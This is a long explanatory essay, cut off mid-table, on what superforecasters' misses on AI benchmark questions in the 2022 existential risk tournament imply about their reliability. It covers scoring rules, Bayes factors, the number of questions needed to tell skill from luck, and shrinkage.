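# What a few correlated AI questions reveal about forecasters' reliability

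## The inference in question and the terms it needs

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues used such tournaments to find "superforecasters", who forecast world politics and economics, mostly a year or two ahead, far more accurately than average. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at only 1.5% of a self-selected pool. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which dealt with catastrophes that could kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human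 extinction by then, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

The first short-run questions have since resolved. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts had given them 24.6%, as FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One could argue that because superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their low estimate of extinction risk deserves less trust.

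Scott Alexander considered an early version of this inference in 2023, in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. A leak had put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Alexander asked whether readers could disregard the 2022 forecasts, and decided that recent events justified only a slight increase in the risk estimates. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

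People also argue in the opposite direction. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one contributor made the case that superforecasters have beaten domain experts before, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk. Both arguments have the same three steps, and each fails if any step fails.

The first step is to infer forecasters' skill from outcomes. This works only if a few bad results are evidence about the forecasters' skill, and not only about their luck in a year when AI surprised nearly everyone.

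Transfer means that skill on some questions carries over to others. A question about a benchmark score two years ahead differs from one about humanity's survival to 2100 in its horizon, its subject and how often anything similar has happened before. FRI wanted to learn how much skill transfers, and *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* set out a plan to correlate participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Karger did not expect much from the first round, and in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would settle who was right.

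The last step goes from the superforecasters' skill to a changed probability, but distrusting them does not by itself show whether to raise or lower an estimate. Someone who thought the risk was 0.01%, and raised that estimate out of respect for the superforecasters, should lower it again on learning that they are unreliable. A reader could also accept the superforecasters' conditional judgement and still raise the estimate, because they now expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can replace human labour across the board) sooner. Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% on the assumption that such AI arrives by 2070.

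### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. About 500 people applied, and FRI's assistants judged who counted as an expert. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection also affected the superforecaster group, because three superforecasters declined to take part, telling Karger they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

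Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, and some people answered all of them. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, the merged teams saw one another's forecasts and reasoning, and individuals could update once more.

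Arguing changed the AI forecasts somewhat. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the ratio stayed near ten to one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

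The final medians come from 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts. The question defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000, so it would count as extinction even if a few thousand people survived. It is unclear how firmly anyone holds a probability this small. FRI put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction was 2%. It then showed them the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. When Karger described this result, FRI had not tried the same thing with superforecasters or experts. Their answers may well be steadier, but nobody had measured by how much.

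### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For questions due in 2024 and 2030, FRI promised to pay forecasters for accuracy from prize money held in escrow. A prize due in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so for those questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that will not resolve in time. The organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the prize. If I expect the other team to research the question and answer in good faith, my best guess at their median is my best guess at the truth.

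A small example from the paper shows how the method can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if all three answers match. They would answer 0 if they were lazy, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Any shared answer is stable, including 0, because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and all three believe that such modelling leads to one number, then only 500 million is stable.

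Other weaknesses are harder to remove. A forecaster who has read a decisive article that the other team has missed does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased does better by copying the bias. For this problem, Karger and colleagues rely on the participants' good track records, which is less reassuring for AI because the quality of their record on AI is in dispute. If superforecasters as a group are biased toward low estimates, the method rewards people for reproducing that bias.

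There is some evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers works on ordinary questions. Karger and colleagues randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them all short-run questions with checkable answers. One group had no incentive for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without one.

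In the XPT, each participant gave a personal estimate of the long-run risks and then predicted the estimates of the superforecasters and of the experts. Only the predictions about other people earned money. The 0.38% and the 3% are medians of the unpaid personal estimates, although Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys. People who scored well on the paid task tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth of each group, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though that fifth included only five experts. This would support the low estimates if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the future well. But the superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Their edge came from predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small social circle who have spent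 years discussing forecasts with one another.

### Scores and odds

When outcomes are known, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and it happens. Their scores are (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. If it had not happened, their scores would have been 0.01 and 0.06.

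The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that such rules reward truthful reporting so long as the organiser pays every forecaster according to score. Someone who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. For example, a person who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 10%.

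The log score, which is also proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the example above, the two forecasters score 2.30 and 1.39. The Brier and log scores treat rare events very differently. If something happens that one person had put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal when two groups differ by a factor of eight about a probability near zero.

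Neither score settles how far a result should change anyone's mind. For that we need Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, to the hypothesis that superforecasters consistently underestimate AI. A bad miss on an AI question has a 60% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor is therefore 3, the odds become 1 to 1, and the reader should now give the hypothesis 50%. A second miss would raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, if it was independent evidence. If one unexpected development caused both misses, the second adds little evidence, and the effective sample size (the number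 of independent questions that would carry as much information) is closer to one than to two.

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between their forecasts. When an event happens that one forecaster put at 10% and the other at 25%, the Bayes factor in favour of the second forecaster's probability is 2.5, and their log scores differ by the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92.

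The same arithmetic explains why people use benchmark questions to judge forecasts of extinction. Suppose AI has not driven humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, for a Bayes factor of 1.03. A person who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would move from 50% to just under 51%. As Alexander pointed out without the numbers, humanity's survival would be almost no evidence about which group was right, so any real evidence about these forecasters has to come from other questions.

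### Three things "reliable" can mean

A reliable forecaster may be one who is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Reliability may also mean telling likely events from unlikely ones, by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Or it may mean having no consistent bias, so that the forecaster doesn't keep expecting too much or too little of the same thing.

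These can differ. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, half are about AI progress and half are about climate technology. In total, 30 events happen, 25 in AI and 5 in climate technology. Three invented forecasters answer every question.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Tells likely from unlikely? | Overall lean | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% for everything | Yes | Not at all | None | 0.21 | 0.61 |
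| Omar | 40% for each event that happens, 5% for each that does not | No | Perfectly | Low (average 15.5%) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Lena | 60% for AI, 0% for climate | No | Partly | None | 0.18 | Infinite |

Omar has the strongest lean but by far the best scores, because sorting the questions so well more than makes up for overly cautious probabilities. A forecaster can therefore have a good Brier score and a serious lean. Lena's log score is infinite because five events happened that Lena had called impossible. Ruth is calibrated over the whole set, with no lean, but is 20 points too low on AI and 20 points too high on climate. These errors cancel, so the overall record does not reveal them.

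Superforecasters earned their name by being calibrated and by telling likely events from unlikely ones, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. Their misses on AI suggest that they lean toward expecting too little on that subject. Both can be true of the same people, so those who cite the track record and those who cite the misses often fail to address each other's point. The argument against the 0.38% estimate depends most on this lean, because distrust of the forecasters alone doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Forecasters who keep expecting too little of AI may also expect too little harm from it, if the harm depends on how capable AI becomes.

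Researchers also know less about calibration at very low probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what they know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Someone can be well calibrated over that whole range and still be unable to tell a one-in-30 chance from a one-in-3,000 chance.

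## What the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published an analysis of them that September. Clancy counts only 59 questions, probably because FRI counts each date as a separate question. For example, participants had to forecast how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

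The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across the full set, as FRI said when it announced the full report. The case against the superforecasters therefore rests on the AI questions, and mainly on four of them. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

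### Four tests of AI ability

MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that a model has to answer without a list of choices. The best models solved about 7% of them until the middle of 2022, when Google's Minerva reached 50% just as the tournament was starting. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%, according to the resolution of a question Barnett (2021) wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus.

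MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from secondary-school to postgraduate level. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. QuALITY is also multiple-choice, but its questions are about articles and stories several thousand words long, and a model usually can't find the answer by skimming. For all three tests, participants forecast the best score that any AI system would achieve by 2024.

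For the fourth question, participants forecast the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest where the world's top secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems over two days. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

FRI reports the following probabilities for what happened. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

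| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on every question, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. There may also have been very few of them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that nine AI experts answered one other question and five answered another. If nine people answered the MATH question, one expert moving from 10% to 50% would raise the group's mean by more than four points.

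### What the percentages measure

On numerical questions, participants gave five percentiles, the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Hadshar describes this format for the question about computing costs, and the benchmark questions probably used it too. To work out what probability a participant gave to the actual result, an analyst has to fill in the curve between the percentiles and then decide which part of it to count.

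Suppose three forecasters predict the top score on a test, which turns out to be 93%. The last two columns assume that probability spreads evenly between neighbouring percentiles, and that Priya's lowest 5% spreads evenly from 84 to 94.

| Forecaster | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th | Chance of 93 or more | Chance of 93 to 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 50 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 9% | 2% |
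| Tom | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 | 35% | 5% |
| Priya | 94 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The Bayes factor depends on the probability each forecaster gave to the actual result, 93, which the last column approximates. By that measure, Tom beats Maya by a factor of 2.5, and Maya beats Priya by a factor of 4. Priya gave by far the highest chance to "93 or more", even though she thought a score as low as 93 very unlikely. Anyone who always predicts 99% will look good on that second measure.

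The probability a forecaster gave to a result at least as high as the actual one still helps show whether they tend to forecast too low. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities would average about 50% over many questions, because outcomes would fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it.

FRI's summary describes its percentages as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes" but doesn't explain how they were calculated. A figure like 43.5% is far too high for one exact score, so the percentages must refer either to a range of scores or to everything at or above the result. The method can make a large difference. For MATH, the AI experts' group forecast had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. That implies little more than a 5% chance of a score of 94.8% or higher, while FRI's figure is 21.4%. Averaging the experts' individual probabilities could explain the gap.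 If four experts gave the result a 5% chance and one gave it 85%, the mean would be 21%, although the median would be 5%.

The IMO figures have another weakness. If participants answered in percentiles, the earliest year each of them named was the one by which they saw a 5% chance of the event happening. Any individual probability below 5% then depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the tail of the distribution, so the superforecasters' 2.3% could easily have been 1% or 4%.

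So the 2.5 in the bottom row of the first table is not a Bayes factor. We can be more confident about which way the evidence points than about how strong it is. Unlike Priya, the experts didn't forecast too high, since even by their figures the results seem to have been toward the top of what they expected. When two groups both forecast too low, the one with the higher forecasts will usually have given the actual result more probability, unless its forecasts were much narrower.

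### The cost of the largest experiment

The experts' median forecast for spending on computing power in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $60 million, compared with the superforecasters' $35 million. Hadshar pooled all the experts here because so few AI specialists had answered. About a third of the pool worked in other fields, such as biology or nuclear weapons.

The teams' written explanations show where the low forecasts came from. One team wrote that its members disagreed mainly about where to start. Those with low forecasts multiplied the cost of existing projects by a modest factor. Those with high forecasts followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a model of AI timelines, and expected rapid growth to continue until it was limited by technology companies' budgets or by the share of GDP that countries have been willing to spend on megaprojects.

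Forecasters who expected little growth in training costs argued that these seemed to have been stuck near $10 million for a few years and that Meta and Google were cutting spending. They also cited DeepMind's research on a model called Chinchilla, which had suggested that developers were making models too large for the data they had. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Some forecasters thought that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon cut back. Those who expected more growth pointed to competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the money that AI products were beginning to earn. The experts' forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, which seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question.

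One argument for forecasting low spending was partly right. A team noted that if the trend of the 2010s continued, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. That was a good reason to expect the trend to slow, but it was consistent with any cost from $10 million to many billions, so it gave no particular support to a figure like $35 million.

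Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, and estimates vary with the method, such as whether they count the rental price of the chips or a share of the purchase price. The research group Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at about $60 million, close to the leaked $63 million for GPT-4. Participants were forecasting the largest experiment up to the end of 2024, so a run from 2023 counts, and the true answer can't be much below $60 million if these estimates are right. Epoch also assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Projecting that trend one more year gives $80 million to $115 million, though the real figure could well be higher.

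By that estimate, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, and the experts' by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. The longer-run forecasts look worse. The superforecasters' answers imply that spending grows by only 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' imply 6% to 20%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute as already falsified.

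FRI's AI averages cover only the four tests, not this question. The question may have counted toward the overall accuracy scores, because FRI says the 38 resolved questions included "other AI progress indicators" but doesn't list them in its summary. The tournament's rules allowed a panel of experts to settle the answer if no authoritative source existed.

### Which results arrive first

A forecasting question needs an outcome that somebody will measure and publish, and in AI that usually means a score on a test that developers already care about. The resolved questions are therefore not a random sample of facts about AI. In 2022, MATH and MMLU were well known, and models still had a lot of room to improve on them. Developers worked hard to raise these scores, so progress was probably faster on them than on tasks that few people were trying to automate.

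Participants in the same tournament also had to forecast how efficiently a model could learn to classify the images in a collection called ImageNet by the end of 2024. One team noticed that OpenAI's public leaderboard for this kind of efficiency had received no submissions. When developers lose interest in a problem, they may make no progress on it, and there may also be no reliable figure to settle the question, so slow progress can easily go unrecorded.

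Prominence doesn't guarantee fast progress, though. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, which were also prominent in 2022. It would therefore be hard to blame the AI misses entirely on FRI's choice of famous tests.

Questions about when something will happen have a different problem, because they resolve early only if the event comes early. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance of happening within three years, on average one of them happens in that time. If we then score only the resolved questions, the record is one event that the forecaster had put at 10%, with a Brier score of 0.81. If we instead score all ten on whether the event happened within three years, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect.

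This objection applies only to the IMO medal question, because the other three AI questions had fixed dates and would have resolved however slowly AI had progressed. Without the IMO question, the average probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts, and the ratio stays at about 2.5. Early resolution therefore explains very little of the gap.

Bad luck doesn't fully excuse the IMO forecast. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 such questions, but the whole tournament had 59, and most of those had fixed dates or dealt with catastrophes. The experts' forecast of 8.6% implies about once in 12 questions, so their miss is easier to attribute to bad luck.

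Some forecasts for a fixed date can also be proved wrong early, but only if they are too low. The record score on a test can't fall, and neither can the cost of the most expensive experiment so far. If someone said in 2022 that no experiment would cost more than $100 million by the end of 2030, a single training run above that cost would prove them wrong, but nobody could prove them right until 2030 was over. People who check such 2030 forecasts today can therefore identify only the ones that were too low.

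### Forecasts still waiting for 2030

The largest untested disagreement about AI's near future is over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligent AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts' probability. If he doesn't, it will be about 1.09 (0.99 / 0.91) in favour of the superforecasters', so a "no" would be much weaker evidence than a "yes".

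However, the 9% is the median of five people. The wider group of 12 to 15 experts from all fields had a median of 3%, which would cut the Bayes factor for a "yes" from 9 to 3. Hadshar also reports that the spread of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' shrank by about 40%. Because the AI experts disagreed more after discussion, their median is a poor guide to what any one of them believed.

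The wording of the questions also matters. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an economic transformation of similar size. Someone who expects Bostrom to be easily persuaded could hold both views, but Hadshar thinks the forecasters' answers look inconsistent. A "yes" from Bostrom would be strong evidence against the 1% figure, but weaker evidence against the superforecasters' forecast about machines replacing workers.

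For a related question with less demanding criteria, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the sort used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median year was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If such a system appears before 2035, the date will be outside the superforecasters' range but may well be inside the experts'. If it doesn't, that will still be little evidence about whether 2046 or 2060 was the better guess.

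The two kinds of forecaster no longer disagree much about dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel and the definition differ from those of 2022, so the numbers don't show how far any individual moved. But they do show that the 1% forecast is a poor guide to what superforecasters think now, even though the tournament will score that forecast.

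Other questions due in 2030 may be more informative because they will resolve however fast AI progresses. FRI lists questions on American spending on computer research and development, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force. Someone can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that economies change slowly, and superforecasters seem to have expected slow change. In the tournament they gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while experts from all fields gave it 19%.

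## How many independent questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions, but the experts were much more accurate at predicting results on the four tests of AI ability. Either result could reflect skill or luck. Suppose for now that the outcomes were independent, although one surprise probably affected all four AI results.

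MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how large a part luck can play. Let one forecaster give an event the probability q and another give it r, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is

(q − X)² − (r − X)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X)

Suppose two forecasters predict the toss of a fair coin. One correctly gives heads a 50% chance, and the other gives it 60%. The mistaken forecaster scores 0.09 better if the coin lands heads and 0.11 worse if it lands tails, which averages to 0.01 worse. Each toss moves the gap 0.10 above or below that average, so on a single question the effect of luck is ten times as large as the effect of skill.

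Only X is random in that formula. For an event with true probability p, X has variance p(1 − p), so the gap has variance 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the variance is at most (q − r)². Over N independent questions the variances add up, and averaging divides the total by N². Let δ be the root mean square difference between the two sets of forecasts (square the difference on each question, take the average, then take the square root). Then

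standard deviation of the average gap ≤ δ/√N

Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities. The other's expected score is worse by (q − p)² on each question, so the expected average gap is δ². By convention, a gap counts as real if it is at least two standard deviations from zero, because luck alone produces one that large only about 5% of the time. The expected gap reaches two standard deviations when δ² = 2δ/√N, which gives N = 4/δ².

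| Typical difference (δ) | Expected gap (δ²) | Questions needed (4/δ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |

Thirty-eight questions would be enough only if the forecasts differed by about 32 percentage points. Four would be enough only if they differed by 100 points, the difference between calling an event impossible and calling it certain.

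The table assumes the noisiest case, in which every event has a 50% chance. If every true probability were 10% or 90%, 4p(1 − p) would be 0.36, so 144 questions would be enough instead of 400. But the expected gap is only an average, and the actual gap will often be smaller. After 400 questions, a forecaster who is typically 10 points off has only about a 2% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities, but the better forecaster's lead exceeds two standard deviations only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five would take about 800 questions.

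MacKay won a prediction contest that the mathematics department at York held for the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches. MacKay finished 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had simply taken probabilities from bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to show skill, so the victory was probably luck.

### Applying the bound to the 2022 tournament

The two groups tied on the full set of 38 questions, but one could still have been clearly better at forecasting. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 points, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores could be as large as 0.016. That is larger than the 0.01 gap between a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and one who is typically 10 points off.

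The four AI tests differ because the gap was so large. If we treat FRI's percentages as forecasts of yes-or-no events, which is only roughly right, the average Brier score was 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. The two groups' forecasts differed by δ = 0.16, so one standard deviation of the gap in scores is at most 0.08, and the actual gap of 0.24 is almost three standard deviations.

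Four questions can produce such a result because the 4/δ² rule assumes that one forecaster is right. When both are wrong in the same direction, the one further off can lose by much more than δ². For example, if an event has an 80% chance and two forecasters give it 10% and 25%, the expected gap is 0.19, although δ² is only 0.02.

Standard deviations are a poor guide with so few questions, but we can also calculate the odds directly. Suppose the four events were independent, and the true probability of each was halfway between the two groups' forecasts, so that neither group had an advantage. The chance of all four happening would be 0.154 × 0.161 × 0.318 × 0.055, or about one in 2,300. Even using the experts' probabilities, it would be only one in 500. Bad luck would be a very poor explanation, and we could conclude that both groups' forecasts had been much too low. The strength of this evidence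 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the events were independent.

### Simulated tournaments

The true probabilities are known in a computer simulation, so it can show how often the better forecaster wins. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each forecaster was off by the same number of percentage points on every question, randomly too high or too low. A forecaster who was off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 in 78% of contests, and one who was off by 20 in 92%. A forecaster who always gave the true probability lost to one who was off by 10 points in 13% of contests, close to the 16% that MacKay calculates.

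Winning against a large field is weaker evidence of skill than winning against a small one. Aldous simulated 300 forecasters whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones varied more, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes on most questions.

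If 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and their squared errors always add up to 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random for each event averages 26, but still has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 30 such rivals, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

When Aldous gave even the best forecasters errors of 10 points or more, they won more often than the others, but many winners were still less accurate forecasters. The model also treats everyone's errors as independent, but real forecasters see much of the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. According to *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), one can roughly estimate how accurate the top scorers are from the spread of scores in a tournament, but only under assumptions that are hard to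 verify.

This matters little when comparing two groups, but more when looking for the participants who did best on the four AI tests in order to adopt their estimates of extinction risk. The top scorers would include people with good judgement about AI, people who forecast high on everything, and people who were lucky. Organisers also originally chose superforecasters by taking the top performers from each year's tournament. Aldous thinks the assumption that a high finish shows ability deserves some scrutiny, though the obvious check is whether the same people keep doing well.

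In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), Nikos Bosse measured how often a standard significance test detects that one forecaster is better than another. Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities at random, compared a forecaster who knew them with others whose forecasts contained random errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. Bosse applied the errors to the logarithm of the odds, because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% (from odds of 17 to 1 to odds of 199 to 1) is a much bigger change in belief than moving from 50% to 55%.

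Forecasters whose errors averaged 6.5 points beat the perfect forecaster in 24% of contests with 50 questions. Forecasters with twice as much noise in their log odds won 8%. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test detected the difference less than half the time.

A difference between forecasters that is too small to detect with 100 questions can still matter for rare catastrophes. If the true probability of extinction is 3%, forecasting 0.38% instead of 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0007. One reader of Bosse's post asked whether such differences matter, and for many everyday purposes they may not.

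### Professionals against bots

Real contests show how much noise to expect. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their strong records, with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. It picks the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so luck on the questions both teams answer doesn't decide which bots make the team.

The head-to-head score is the bots' log score minus the professionals' log score, multiplied by 100, so it is negative when the professionals did better. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the result.

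| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The April to June 2025 contest had 93 questions, more than enough to detect a 20-point gap. Metaculus gives a p-value of 0.00001, so if the teams had been equally good, the professionals would have led by this much in only one of 100,000 such contests. In early 2026, 99 questions were not enough to show that the professionals were better.

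The summer 2026 contest was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart in more than nine contests out of ten. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be several points better. If the true gap is 0.26 points, detecting it would take about 600 times as many questions.

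The confidence intervals also imply noise of about 42 points per question in the contest with the 20-point gap. With 38 questions, the standard error would have been about 7 points, and the gap would still have been clear. With four questions, it would have been 21 points, slightly larger than the gap. By early 2026 the noise had fallen to about 18 points per question, probably because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. In MacKay's bound, the noise likewise shrinks along with δ.

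On this scale, the domain experts led the superforecasters by about 104 points on the four AI tests, five times the professionals' largest lead over the bots. The experts were probably not so much better at forecasting in general, especially as the two groups tied on the full set of questions. They may have known more about AI, or they may have tended to expect fast progress in a period when progress was fast.

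### How much weight to put on a short record

A reader who sees a large gap on a few questions should combine it with what they already know about how much forecasters differ. Define a forecaster's true skill as their average score over an endless supply of similar questions, and suppose it varies across forecasters with mean m and standard deviation τ. After n independent questions, a forecaster's observed average x equals their true skill plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on one question.

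If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each source of information by one divided by its variance. The record gets n/σ² and the prior average gets 1/τ². The record's share of the total is therefore

w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

and the estimate of skill is wx + (1 − w)m. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results from small samples back toward the average. The ratio σ²/τ² is the number of questions at which the record and the prior count equally.

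| σ²/τ² | Weight on 4 questions | Weight on 38 questions | Weight on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
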